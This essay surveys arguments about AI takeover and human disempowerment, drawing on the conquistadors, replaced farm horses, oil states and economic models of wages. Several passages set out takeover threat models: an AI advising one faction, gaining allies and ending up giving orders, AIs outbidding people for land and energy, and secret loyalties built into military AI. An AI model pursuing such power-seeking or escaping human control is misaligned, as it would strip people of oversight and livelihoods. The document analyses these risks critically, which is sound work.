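The conquerors' technical lead was modest. Their enemies could kill men in steel armour, and Afonso's sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. If he is right, an AI might be able to take power with better software for drones, hacking, intelligence work and propaganda, without swarms of tiny robots that build copies of themselves.

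Equipment can't be the whole explanation, then, and Kokotajlo guesses that better strategy and diplomacy explain the rest. He attributes this advantage to experience, since Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. No AI has experience of taking over a world, but Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might make up for that.

The conquerors also knew little at the start. Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire and had to learn about its politics on the way there. An AI that began with a few facts about its makers could also learn more about them.

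The conquistadors also fought one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war. Kokotajlo infers that AI systems could compete fiercely with one another and still push people out of power.

He concludes that a small AI taking over the world in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people often assume. He warns that he is not a historian, that he had not studied the cases in detail, and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. After readers brought up the epidemics, he added the condition "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He withdrew that condition after reading three long histories.

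In a later review of his essay on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo says it held up well. To show why the disagreement matters, he cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had put the chance of an AI takeover at only 40% even if AI systems had already escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Kokotajlo thought this far too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with four co-authors in April 2025, links to the essay and has a similar plot. In its worse ending, AI systems gain power mostly by being useful to the American and Chinese governments. They kill nearly everyone once people are in the way of their factories and solar panels.

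Afonso is the weakest of the three cases. Kokotajlo says Afonso completed his plan by 1513, but Afonso did not take Hormuz until 1515 and never took Aden. His career shows that a small force could take valuable ports from stronger states, but that is much less than taking over the world.

### Disease and local allies

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, objected that epidemics had brought down the American societies. In his view, this also explains why the Portuguese got only ports in India, where no epidemic helped them. Kokotajlo answered that Afonso succeeded without disease, and that even a 90% loss of population would have left the defenders with overwhelming numbers. An advantage of 1,000 to 1, for example, would still be 100 to 1. Barnett replied that a society with such losses may have nobody left to give orders or carry them out, so its strength falls by much more than 90%.

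The dates partly support each of them. The 90% loss took a century, and Cortés took Moctezuma hostage before any epidemic reached Mexico, so disease played no part in his first success. But that success lasted less than eight months, and smallpox had already reached the city by the time he returned to take it for good.

Kokotajlo tried to guard against reading the histories in his own favour. *Predictions questions about conquistadors* lists what he expected to conclude, how sure he was, and the results. He had been 80% confident that he would give Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without disease. Afterwards he did, and thought the chance might exceed 50%. A 10% chance is enough to show that such a conquest was possible, but low enough that disease could have decided the outcome.

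Kokotajlo had proposed that diplomatic skill helped explain what steel and horses could not. He had put 65% on finding that the Aztecs were worse at diplomacy, but afterwards he called the answer unclear. He found better evidence for an advantage in information. Pizarro had talked to Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. However, Kokotajlo graded his own predictions, and he used a nineteenth-century history that one commenter considered badly out of date.

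The same commenter argued that Cortés and Pizarro had brought down young and unpopular empires by relying on local allies, much as Restall says. Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were essential and builds them into his theory. In his June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that 98% of Cortés's army were native allies and describes military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which a conqueror wins a battle, gains allies who want to be on the winning side, and uses them in the next battle. An AI could similarly advise one group of people in a conflict with another. Its human allies would do the fighting, and by the end the AI might be giving the orders.

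This is a good answer to the claim that the Spaniards did not really win by themselves, but it doesn't explain why their allies became subjects. In Tlaxcala's case, that had much to do with Spanish reinforcements and epidemics. People who allied with an AI would be in the same position only if it could keep growing stronger without their consent. As long as its computers are in their buildings and run on their electricity, they have leverage over it that Tlaxcala never had over Spain.

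### Counting the conquests that failed

Kokotajlo considers the objection that he picked his cases because they were successes, and rejects it. He argues that three men from the same small region conquered so much within about thirty years that luck seems an unlikely explanation. He also had never heard of Afonso before the morning he wrote the essay. He predicted from the other two cases that a third such conqueror must exist, looked for one, and found Afonso.

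He chose cases that ended in conquest and then looked for what they had in common, a problem called selection on the outcome. Suppose 100 expeditions had a modest technical lead and 5 of them conquered a state, while another 100 had no lead and 5 of them also succeeded. Someone who read only about the first 5 victors would find a technical lead every time and might well credit it with the victories. Someone who counted all 200 expeditions would see that the lead made no difference and that 95% of the expeditions that had one failed.

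When someone at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. Expeditions also failed in other ways, as the rounded figures in this table show.

| Attempt | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ayllón's Spanish colony on the coast of Georgia or South Carolina | 1526 | about 600 settlers came, and some 150 survivors left within months |
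| Narváez in Florida | 1528–36 | about 300 men went inland, and four reached Mexico |
| De Soto in the American Southeast | 1539–43 | about half of 600 men came back, without founding a colony |
| Spain against the Maya | 1527–1697 | the last independent Maya kingdom held out for 170 years |
| Spain against the Mapuche in Chile | 1550–1641 | the Mapuche destroyed the towns south of the Biobío River, and Spain accepted the river as a border |
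| Portugal in Morocco | 1578 | King Sebastian and about 8,000 of his soldiers died in one battle |
| English settlers at Roanoke, off North Carolina | 1587–90 | about 115 colonists disappeared |

Adding these seven to Kokotajlo's three would give a success rate of 30%, but that number is meaningless because the seven were included in the table for having failed or stalled. An unbiased count would need a rule for what qualifies as an attempt, such as every armed European expedition of at least 100 men that tried to take inhabited land between 1490 and 1600. Researchers would have to apply the rule without knowing the results. For each attempt, they would record the size of the force, its equipment, its allies, any epidemic and the kind of state it faced. They would also have to decide whether taking a port counts as success.

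Kokotajlo can fairly dismiss the failures of Narváez and Ayllón, because they found no empire to conquer. The failures in Chile and Morocco are harder to dismiss. In Morocco, Sebastian had guns and a deposed sultan as an ally, but the Moroccans had guns too. In Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight cavalry and became horsemen themselves. Neither they nor the Maya had an emperor whom the Spaniards could take hostage, and the commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions thought this made the Maya's many small states more resilient. Centralised states seem to have been easier to capture whole, which would make it risky to give one AI system control of a government or an army.

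One real case is enough to show that a small force can occasionally win, so the missing failures matter only for estimating how likely that is. Even a low chance of success is not very reassuring if there will be many attempts. With a 5% chance of success each time, 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts would not be independent, because both sides learn from each one.

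### Horses and tractors

Another comparison, between workers and horses, involves no war. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people's role in production would shrink just as the role of horses had shrunk until tractors replaced all the horses. Leontief had already used horses in *Is technological unemployment inevitable* (Leontief 1979) to mock the usual measure of productivity, output per worker. If tractors reduce the number of horses from 50 to 5 while the harvest stays at 100, output per horse rises from 2 to 20. The remaining horses then look ten times as productive, even though their owner is about to get rid of them.

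Horses did well for most of the industrial age. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that in 1831 the owner of a coach service foresaw "annihilation" by the railways. He was right about coaches on the same routes, but canals and railways carried so much more freight that total demand for horses held up or grew, because horses still had to haul goods to and from the station. Tractors then improved in small steps. The same essay notes that rubber tyres, for example, let them haul loads and drive between distant fields. It warns that AI could likewise replace people in a few narrow tasks for years and in nearly all tasks later.

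The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to Albrecht's *You are not a horse*. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms. Farmers bred fewer foals and sold old animals for slaughter. The country as a whole gained from this change. Steckel and White (2012) estimate in *Engines of Growth* that farm machinery raised national output by more than 8%.

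The historian Matthew Lowenstein, of the Hoover Institution, treats the horses as a warning about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. His argument is based on opportunity cost, which is what an owner gives up by not using a resource for something else. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. Once tractors could do the work, feeding millions of horses meant giving up the food or money this land could otherwise produce. People were fond of horses, but not enough to give that up. In the earlier arithmetic, p had fallen below m, r was high, and k was close to zero.

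Lowenstein argues that an AI with goals of its own would have the same reason to take land and energy that people need, even if it bore them no ill will. He does not expect competition between several AIs to protect people. Competition may fail to protect them for the same reason it did not protect farm horses. It gave each farmer more reason to switch to tractors, because a farmer who kept his horses out of affection had higher costs than his neighbours.

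People still keep horses they don't need. According to industry surveys, the United States has more than 6 million horses today, mostly for riding and sport. These horses are provided for, in a sense, but the population is much smaller than it once was, and the owners set the terms.

### What trade guarantees

Economists often answer such fears with the principle of comparative advantage. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* illustrates it with a master weaver who is better than his apprentice at everything. The apprentice should still wind the bobbins, because the workshop loses less by using an hour of his time than an hour of the master's. David Ricardo illustrated the principle with England and Portugal. According to *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, England in his example needs 220 hours to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs only 170. Portugal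 is better at making both, yet both countries save work if Portugal makes the wine for both and England makes the cloth.

The same holds for a person and an AI system. Suppose each can do this much in a day:

| | Reports | or meals |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1,000 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 5 |

The AI gives up 10 reports for every meal it makes, and the person only a fifth of a report. Suppose they trade one meal for two reports. The person makes 5 meals, eats 3 and trades 2 for 4 reports. Working alone, she could have written only 0.4 of a report after making her 3 meals. The AI gets 2 meals for 4 reports, when it would have had to give up 20 to make them itself. Both gain from the trade, even though the AI is better at both cooking and writing reports.

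But the person needs a field to produce her meals. Suppose the AI could put solar panels on the field and earn the equivalent of 20 meals a day. If she owns the field and the law protects her, she can lease it out and live better than before. If she rents it, she can pay at most 2 meals a day and still eat, so her landlord will prefer the AI. She then has only her labour to sell. If an AI can do a day of her work using machine time worth half a meal, nobody will pay her more than that. She still gains from trade, because half a meal is better than nothing, but she can't live on it.

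*AGI will not make labor worthless* concedes that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that they will have enough to eat. It predicts that they will do well anyway because they will own the AIs and spend part of the proceeds on goods and services that other people produce. That may be a good answer to fears about jobs, but it doesn't answer Lowenstein or Kokotajlo, who worry about AIs that nobody controls any longer.

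Albrecht objects that even the replacement of horses took several steps, and that the argument from what AI can do to the uselessness of people leaves more steps unstated. Horses were used for little except pulling and carrying. They also owned nothing and could not vote, bargain or fight for their pastures. People can do all of these things, and in Britain a legal right to relief and the threat of revolt won them concessions that had little to do with their value as workers. This seems the most important difference between people and horses, but it would protect people less if AI systems came to run the courts, count the votes and command the weapons. Owning land did not save Native American farmers or the Moriori when the other side decided whose title counted.

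Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, makes a more hopeful argument. In his model, an AI that wants to acquire as much as possible still does not take everything. He draws on older economic ideas about rulers. One is that a ruler who expects to stay has an interest in what his subjects produce. Suppose people produce 100 units a year if they keep everything, and one unit less for each percentage point the ruler takes. If he takes half, they produce 50 and he gets 25. If he takes it all, they stop working and he gets nothing after the first year. Rival rulers can restrain him further if people can leave.

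The same logic made a short stay so deadly in the Congo Free State. It protects people only while they produce something the AI wants that is worth more than their food and land, a condition Lowenstein's horses no longer met.

*Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, an essay from March 2026, objects that both sides of this exchange count gains and losses but neglect autonomy, the ability to survive when others turn hostile. Its example is American industry, which gained from moving production abroad but became dependent on China even for military supplies. People who came to rely on AIs for food, defence and government might gain from every trade and still end up unable to refuse the next one. The author sees Kokotajlo's essay as an attempt to think about AI in terms of power instead of efficiency, but he admits that economic thinkers predicted the spread of AI and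 the huge investment in it rather well.

### How AI systems differ from conquerors

People build, train and deploy the AI systems that could take power from them, whereas the Aztecs had no say in Cortés's upbringing and could not examine or test him before he sailed. AI companies can test a system before they release it, and governments can forbid its release. *All Watched Over*, an essay from July 2026, accepts that power may by default end up with a few organisations or with AI itself, but argues that people and legislators can still choose otherwise. AI also depends on power stations and chip factories that people run, as Māori gun owners depended on European traders for gunpowder.

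The fact that humans build AI systems has a drawback as well. Companies and governments put these systems into their own offices and armies because the systems are useful there, while Cortés had to talk his way into Tenochtitlan. A company that fears its rivals may also cut its tests short.

The ability to copy AI systems mostly increases the danger. Raising an army of people from birth takes about twenty years, while copying an AI requires only more computers. Copying could also help AIs avoid a limit that human empires faced. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, someone asked why no empire had covered the world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Another participant said that large premodern empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached perhaps 110 million, soon split in a war of succession. Identical copies of an AI might have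 less reason to split. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

But copies share their weaknesses, so a flaw that testers find in one is in all the others. A rival could also steal a copy, which might end an AI's lead over all other AIs. Security experts at AI companies told Kokotajlo that Chinese intelligence had probably already got into their companies. Ending the AI's lead would not necessarily help people if the copies cooperated, or if the thieves were less careful with theirs.

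The third difference is that nobody knows what aims an advanced AI would have. The conquistadors arrived wanting gold, land, rank and converts. An AI's aims come from its training and might include nothing that conquest could bring, in which case none of these precedents would apply. Companies would like to choose those aims, but Kokotajlo says nobody can yet do this reliably.

This uncertainty also means that an AI could be worse for people than the Spaniards were. The Spaniards had some use for living people because they needed miners and farmers. Their king and church wanted subjects and converts, so they put some limits on the conquerors, though these worked poorly. An AI with aims unlike any human's might have no use for people.

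## Owners who no longer need workers, 2013 to 2026

An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted might still be bad for most people if those owners no longer needed them. In this second argument about AI, the early holders are again people, either the founders and shareholders of a few companies or the governments behind them. They could do harm without conquering anyone if they stopped hiring and later stopped paying for schools and hospitals that no longer earned them anything.

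The argument grew out of a milder worry about jobs. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University classed 47% of American jobs as at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Critics replied that machines take over tasks, not whole jobs, and a task-based study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the share at 9% in 2016. Ten years after the Oxford estimate, American unemployment was below 4%.

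In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson drew mainly on the history of older machines, including the ones that ruined the handloom weavers. They concluded that new technology raises wages only when it makes workers more useful and when workers have enough power to claim a share. They worried about "so-so automation", which replaces people without producing much more. They expected AI to lower many people's wages, but they did not think it was advancing fast enough to cause mass joblessness.

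### Colonised societies as a precedent

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) asks what would happen if AI went much further than that and became artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. He calls the outcome a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but catastrophic, and he thinks three mechanisms could bring it about.

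One is economic concentration. Governments that fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help to finance them and guard their secrets. With this backing, the companies can buy up their suppliers and customers. They can also raise prices once a customer depends on them. Suppose an accounting firm earns 100 and pays its staff 70, for a profit of 30. It replaces the staff with AI that costs 20, and its profit rises to 80. Once the staff have gone, the AI company can raise its price to 65. The firm still makes 35, slightly more than before, but the AI company now takes 45 of the 50 the firm had saved.

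In another mechanism, classes stop depending on each other. A feudal lord could treat his peasants brutally, but he needed them to grow his food, as well as a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots for its own household. The robots cook, clean and farm the family's land. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the state has no sales, profits or payroll to tax.

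The last is a collapse in people's skills. In 2023 the program AlphaCode 2 outperformed 85% of the participants in programming contests. Students who hear this may decide not to learn programming. If many do, the program might outperform 95% of the next generation without improving, and employers would then have more reason to use it. Skills also help people learn other skills, and children copy the adults around them, so the decline could spread.

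Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is colonialism's effect on Indigenous societies, many of which could no longer maintain ways of working and living together that had lasted for thousands of years. The comparison fits the collapse of skills better than the other two mechanisms, but even there the causes were different. Colonial governments took land, removed children and suppressed ceremonies by force, whereas nobody in Carvalho's story forces students to stop learning. People also kept studying chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, though very few make a living from it.

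The weavers may be a closer match, because a machine made their skill worthless and most of their descendants learned other trades. Carvalho answers that earlier machines replaced muscle, so people could move to work that required more thought. If AI does that work too, people may have no other work to move to.

### Oil states as a precedent

In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AGI resembles an oil field more than a plough or a steam engine. It takes enormous capital to produce, a few companies and states will probably control it, and the income from it does not depend on what ordinary people can do. Governments now build schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax, and Drago and Laine expect that reason to disappear.

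They also suggest checking whether this is happening by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5% across OECD countries, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue. If taxes on AI companies moved other governments toward the Saudi figure, the curse would be beginning.

As the earlier comparison of Kuwait and Equatorial Guinea showed, a government can live on oil and still look after its citizens. Drago and Laine acknowledge this and cite a similar comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality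 was still 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats to the ruler, such as the long rebellion Oman's sultan had faced.

Drago and Laine don't expect such threats to work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot rebels early and defeat them with drones. Even a ruler who made concessions might withdraw them later. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions that exist before the money arrives, as in Norway, and in technology that keeps people's work valuable.

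Two differences between AI companies and oil states weaken the comparison with oil. Oil in the ground keeps most of its value while the owner does nothing, but an AI model loses much of its value when a rival releases a better one. An AI company therefore has to keep spending and may have little left over to live on as a rentier. Most oil states also sell to foreigners, whereas AI companies sell largely to businesses whose customers live on wages. Drago and Laine reply that companies could eventually trade mostly with one another in land, energy, chips and robots, and do without ordinary consumers.

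### Losing influence without a villain

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss of influence that could happen without greedy owners or scheming AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they cannot work without human labour and judgement. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work, people lose most of that income and the influence that comes with spending it.

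Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about the state on the example of oil states and on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers gave their subjects more say because they needed their taxes and military service. They add that soldiers and officials can refuse an order, and that replacing them with AI removes this check on the government.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be richer than today but decide less and less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever while other people run the states they live in. In the absolute version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

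Perhaps their most important point is about the usual remedy, which is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Nobody would have to starve, but citizens would depend for everything on a government that no longer needed them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. Building AI takes chip factories, power grids and a good deal of political order, so a country whose institutions were falling apart might not be able to keep developing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

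### Seizing power with few helpers

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, offers one such explanation, starting from the premise that even dictators have always needed other people to obey them. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners took power in Moscow but gave up within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that obeyed one person would remove this obstacle.

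The report describes three ways this could happen. A president or company head could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or the government later adopts. Or a few people could keep for themselves AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning and hacking. Davidson and his colleagues think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officers, and that even established democracies are at risk.

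A coup of this kind requires AI only in the jobs where a refusal would matter, such as those of soldiers and police. That makes the danger easier to watch than a slow loss of influence, since a parliament can find out how many weapons need a human to fire them, provided the army answers honestly.

### How wages could fall below subsistence

Several of these arguments depend on people being unable to live on their wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how that could happen. Its historical example is the world before the Industrial Revolution, when population grew on limited farmland and wages stayed close to the minimum needed to survive.

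The argument uses a standard formula for a country's output. Let L be labour, K capital such as factories and roads, W land and A the level of technology. With some invented exponents, output is

A × L^0.5 × K^0.3 × W^0.2

In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is

0.5 × A × K^0.3 × W^0.2 / L^0.5

Wages therefore rise with technology, capital and land, and fall as labour becomes more plentiful. AGI that can do everything a worker does counts as more labour. In this table, land stays the same, wages start at 100, and a person needs 15 to live.

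| Situation | Labour | Capital | Technology | Wage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| AI workers multiply faster than factories | 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Factories catch up | 100 | 100 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Technology improves as well | 100 | 100 | 5 | 199 | 199 |
| Much later, when technology has reached its limit | 1 billion | 1 billion | 5 | 8 | 79 million |

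People can therefore do badly at first, well for a while, and then badly again. Epoch AI considers the good period plausible and thinks it could last many years. The pessimism about the long run comes from land and energy, which investment cannot increase without limit, and from the assumption that technology cannot improve forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

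In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence because workers died, labour became scarce and pay recovered. AI workers don't need food, so the floor under wages becomes the cost of running an AI, which could be much lower than the cost of keeping a person alive.

All this depends on AGI being able to fully replace people, including in physical work. If customers prefer human nurses or the law requires human judges, those jobs can keep paying well. The exponents also matter a great deal, since a smaller share for land would make the fall in the last row much slower. One writer for Epoch AI guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125, but these are personal judgements and don't come from the formula.

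### Does it help that AI spreads quickly?

Ngāpuhi kept their lead in muskets for about twelve years. Leads in AI have been far shorter, so a group trying to use one to conquer its neighbours would have much less time than Hongi Hika had. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, and the gap still seemed to be a matter of months in 2026.

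But even a few months can leave a visible gap. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists a September 2026 score of 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on an index that combines several tests. The same month, SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* that Xiaomi claimed 46 for its open MiMo-V2.6-Pro and said this put it ahead of other open models.

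A short lead could also matter more than it used to. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI systems doing research could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the present speed, a three-month lead would equal about thirty months of progress today. He also writes that the labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of human researchers.

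People who have a model also need the computing power to run enough copies of it. Ngāti Pāoa had 100 muskets at Mauinaina and lost to an army with about 1,000. Similarly, if a company can run a million copies of a model and a small town can afford only a hundred, the company has 10,000 times as many AI workers, and the town hardly has enough to be useful.

Carvalho takes seriously the hopeful possibility that AGI could be cheap enough to build and run for every country to have its own, so that no company could punish people by cutting them off. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that it said had cost only $5.58 million to train. But Carvalho notes that running AI on difficult tasks may still take a great deal of computing power, and that governments might restrict open models for security reasons.

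The spread of AI protects people from a monopoly or a coup much better than it protects their wages. Māori who got muskets could defend their land, but an accountant who downloads a free AI that does accounting has to compete with everyone else who downloaded it. The more widely it spreads, the less anyone will pay for accounting. Carvalho's second and third mechanisms also work without a monopoly.

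### Would relief be cheap enough to get?

Suppose a country produces 100 a year and its people consume all of it. If AI raises output to 1,000, giving everyone today's average consumption would take 100, or a tenth of output. Replacing only lost wages would take even less. In the second row of the wage table, output rises tenfold and people's total wages fall from 50 to 5, so replacing the missing 45 would take 4.5% of output.

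This assumes that food and housing do not rise in price relative to other goods. If a fifth of what people buy depends on land and energy, and the price of those goods rises tenfold relative to the rest, today's consumption would cost 80 + 200 = 280, or 28% of output. The country could still afford this, but the burden would be much heavier.

Optimists can point out that OECD governments already spend about a fifth of national output on pensions, health care and other social programmes, and that many of the people who benefit will never work again. These countries became more generous as they grew richer. A society with ten times the output could support everyone without its owners noticing much change in how they lived.

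But governments have sometimes failed to support people even when it was cheap to do so. The British government closed the Irish soup kitchens in 1847 although it could easily have paid for them. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have built clinics with a small part of their oil money. Drago and Laine add that competition could make even a small tax seem expensive, because a state that spends a tenth of its output on people might fall behind one that spends that tenth on more AI.

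People outside the countries that own AI have more reason to worry. Rich donor countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024, according to the OECD. The recipients cannot vote in those countries, and many live on very little even though a somewhat larger share would make a big difference to them. Carvalho expects most governments to have trouble taxing AI companies based in the United States, because the companies can record their profits in tax havens. A country could then lose its workers' incomes to AI without getting any of the revenue.

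### Votes, taxes and shares

People would start with rights that the Irish poor and the Moriori did not have, and they would not lose their vote by losing their jobs. Pensioners no longer work, but they vote in large numbers, and governments find it very hard to cut their pensions. Norway shows that a democracy can keep control of an enormous income that few people produce. AI might even be easier to tax than some other kinds of wealth, because a data centre is large, needs a power line and cannot be moved quickly.

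Pensioners, though, live among working people who expect to retire, and Norway still needs its workers. Nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly any voters were useful to the state as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites gave people the vote because they feared a revolution. If so, elites might see less need to let people vote once revolt became hopeless. Carvalho cites research on China, where local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and had less unrest afterwards. He thinks rulers might still keep elections. People might hand over power willingly because events were moving too fast for them to follow, or spend their time in virtual worlds designed for them by AI. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect elections to continue while politicians rely on AI to advise them and write laws.

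Shares could give people an income without a job, but most people own too few. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine tenths of the shares that Americans own, according to the Federal Reserve. About four in ten adults own none, so they would get no income this way. If a family had $50,000 in shares and their value grew tenfold along with the economy, the family would have $500,000. At 4% a year, that would pay $20,000, enough to survive on at today's prices.

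Shares, like land, protect their owners only while courts respect the owners' legal title. So whether political rights survive probably matters more than how many people own shares at the start.

### What would the owners want?

Settlers in Tasmania and California wanted land that other people lived on. It is less clear what ordinary people have that AI owners would want.

Owners who no longer need workers still need electricity and land. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2 as the largest in operation in September, at about 946 megawatts. At full power it would use as much electricity as nearly 800,000 average American homes. Running it on solar panels alone might take roughly 100 square kilometres of land. Using that much land would seriously affect the neighbours, but a thousand such centres would need only about 1% of the land in the United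 States. At this scale, owners can buy what they need. In the earlier arithmetic, r, the rent of emptied land, is low for almost all the land where people live.

This could change if AI and robots multiplied as they do in the last row of the wage table. Epoch AI points out that land might then become so scarce that people could not afford food. This could happen without anyone wanting people gone, just as farmers replaced their horses without disliking them.

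Owners might also see people as a threat, because a large population without work can riot or vote to tax AI companies heavily. In the most speculative part of his paper, Carvalho imagines a small elite with robots that sees no reason for everyone else to exist. But rich people have generally protected themselves from the poor by paying for walls, guards and sometimes welfare, and killing millions of people takes a lot of organisation and hatred. Most owners would also have friends and relatives who had lost their jobs.

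The settler frontier seems to be a poor precedent for AI owners, at least until land becomes much scarcer. But those in power can neglect people without wanting their land, as Equatorial Guinea shows.

### Money, jobs and rules by October 2026

The money has gone to a small number of companies. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) that OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of nearly $70 billion a year. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's annual rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together, that is about 1% of the more than $12 trillion Americans earn each year in wages and salaries. Both young companies have grown very fast, but no government could yet fund itself by taxing their revenue.

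Computing power is at least as concentrated. Google's owner Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, most of it in data centres, Tom's Hardware reported, using figures compiled by the Financial Times. That is about twice the $335 billion that, according to Carvalho, private investors put into AI in the United States from 2013 to 2023, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Many of the four companies' chips come from one supplier, Nvidia, which took in $96.2 billion in the three months to July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*.

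Evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but did not find that AI had displaced workers in general. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may also explain part of the gap. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) used Danish records and found almost no effect on pay or hours, but its data came from the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do much less.

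Programming is where owners come closest to doing without workers. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI, Claude, had written over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%. Something other than writing code was limiting releases, and people may still be needed for it.

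Governments have begun to regulate AI developers, mostly for safety. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In September 2026 six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

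None of these rules gives people who lose their jobs a share of the income from AI. OpenAI once had a partial version of such a rule. It capped what investors could earn, and everything above the cap was supposed to benefit humanity through the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The nonprofit could use income from those shares to support people who can no longer live on their wages, but no law requires it to.
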